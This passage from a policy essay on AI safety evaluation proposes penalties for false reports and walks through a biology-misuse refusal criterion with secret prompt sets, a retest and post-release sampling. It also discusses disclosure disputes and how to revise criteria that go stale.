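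Penalties should apply to false or selective reports, not to bad scores. If admitting a failure is punished as heavily as hiding it, companies will hide more failures. A developer that finds its own error and corrects it promptly, as xAI did with its Grok 4.6 results, should face little or no penalty. Penalties can still make reports vaguer, just as they can make safety frameworks vaguer. If the rules list what a report must include, such as the exact model version and the number of runs, omitting any of it is also a violation.

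Assessors also need to face penalties for poor work. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body that inspects auditors and can revoke their credentials. This body would also have to repeat some of the auditors' work, as the colleges did in Gujarat.

### One criterion from proposal to verdict

The rules are easier to judge when they work together. Suppose a developer wants approval for a model that should refuse dangerous biology requests.

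1. The developer proposes a limit of 8 percent harmful answers. It hands over all its earlier results, including a rate of 6 percent for an unfinished version of the model.
2. A public agency sets the limit at 5 percent and publishes its reasons, including an estimate of how much more misuse an 8 percent limit would allow.
3. The agency assigns an assessor, which writes 2,200 prompts in several languages. It gives the developer 200 for practice and keeps two sets of 1,000 secret.
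4. The developer uses the practice prompts to show that the grader counts some textbook biology as harmful. The assessor corrects the grading guide and records the change.
5. The agency publishes the plan with a date. The plan names the model version and its standing instructions, allows at most 38 harmful answers, and permits one retest with at most 36. The agency also publishes hashes of the secret prompts.
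6. The assessor runs the first set on a version of the model without safeguards, to confirm that the prompts draw harmful answers and that the grader recognises them. It then tests the release version, which gives 44 harmful answers.
7. The assessor shows the developer those 44 prompts and answers, and retires the prompts. The developer disputes nine. A panel that doesn't know the total upholds three objections, which leaves 41.
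8. The agency declares a failure. The measured rate is 4.1 percent, but the upper confidence bound is 5.3 percent.
9. The developer retrains the model and uses its retest, on the second secret set. This time the model gives 27 harmful answers. The agency declares a pass with an expiry date, and publishes both results.
10. After release, the assessor samples real conversations on dates that the developer doesn't know. If the model does clearly worse than the limit, the agency reopens the case.

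The retest has a stricter limit because it gives a model another chance to pass by luck. A model with a true rate of 5 percent has about a 4 percent chance of passing the first test and a 2 percent chance of passing the retest, so its overall chance of passing is about 6 percent.

The procedure may have failed a good model in the first test, because it required the developer to prove that the true rate was below the limit, and the measured rate of 4.1 percent only suggested this. The developer still had a lot of influence. It corrected the grading guide and won three of its nine objections, but it had to make its arguments either before the test or to people who didn't know what would change the verdict.

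### Secret tests and the right to object

The procedure lets a government keep a product off the market because of questions that almost nobody has seen. Researchers can't repeat the test to find out whether the questions are bad. Companies in most other fields can read the standard they have to meet, and a developer can fairly ask for the same.

The developer can see most of the evaluation material in advance. The threshold, the method, the grading guide and some of the questions, such as the practice set, can be public. The developer doesn't need the remaining questions before the test. After a failure, it does need to see the evidence against it, so the assessor should disclose the disputed items and replace them. In the example, this used up 44 prompts, which is a manageable number. Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration for disputes that the normal review can't settle.

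The assessor can give outsiders old questions after retiring them, except for prompts that would themselves teach someone about weapons. For such details, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in its report. Readers then have to trust the third party, which is a real loss of scrutiny, but publishing the questions would make the next score nearly worthless and, in this field, might be dangerous.

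### Criteria that go stale

A criterion may become useless within a year because the model has learned to use new tools or because every model now passes. Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards turn into box-ticking, but that flexible ones encourage companies to shop for a favorable opinion. They suggest setting lasting goals and allowing the practices to change.

In the biology example, the amount of misuse that the agency will tolerate stays the same, while the prompts, attack methods and grader can change. The agency could review these three every six months and apply the new versions to models that start testing afterwards. A pass should also expire. Staufer and colleagues want reports to state what would make their findings obsolete, such as substantial further training or a new use for the model.

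A serious danger may be discovered halfway through a test. An assessor should be free to add a test at any time, and the agency should be able to stop a release based on the result. The added test shouldn't replace the registered one, though, or a developer could offer an easier test in exchange for one its model was about to fail. Late changes could then make passing harder but never easier. This is unfair to a developer that has planned its release around the published rule, and some releases will be delayed for weeks by a danger that turns out not to exist. Agencies would have to use the power rarely and explain each use, or developers would have little reason to take the published criterion seriously.
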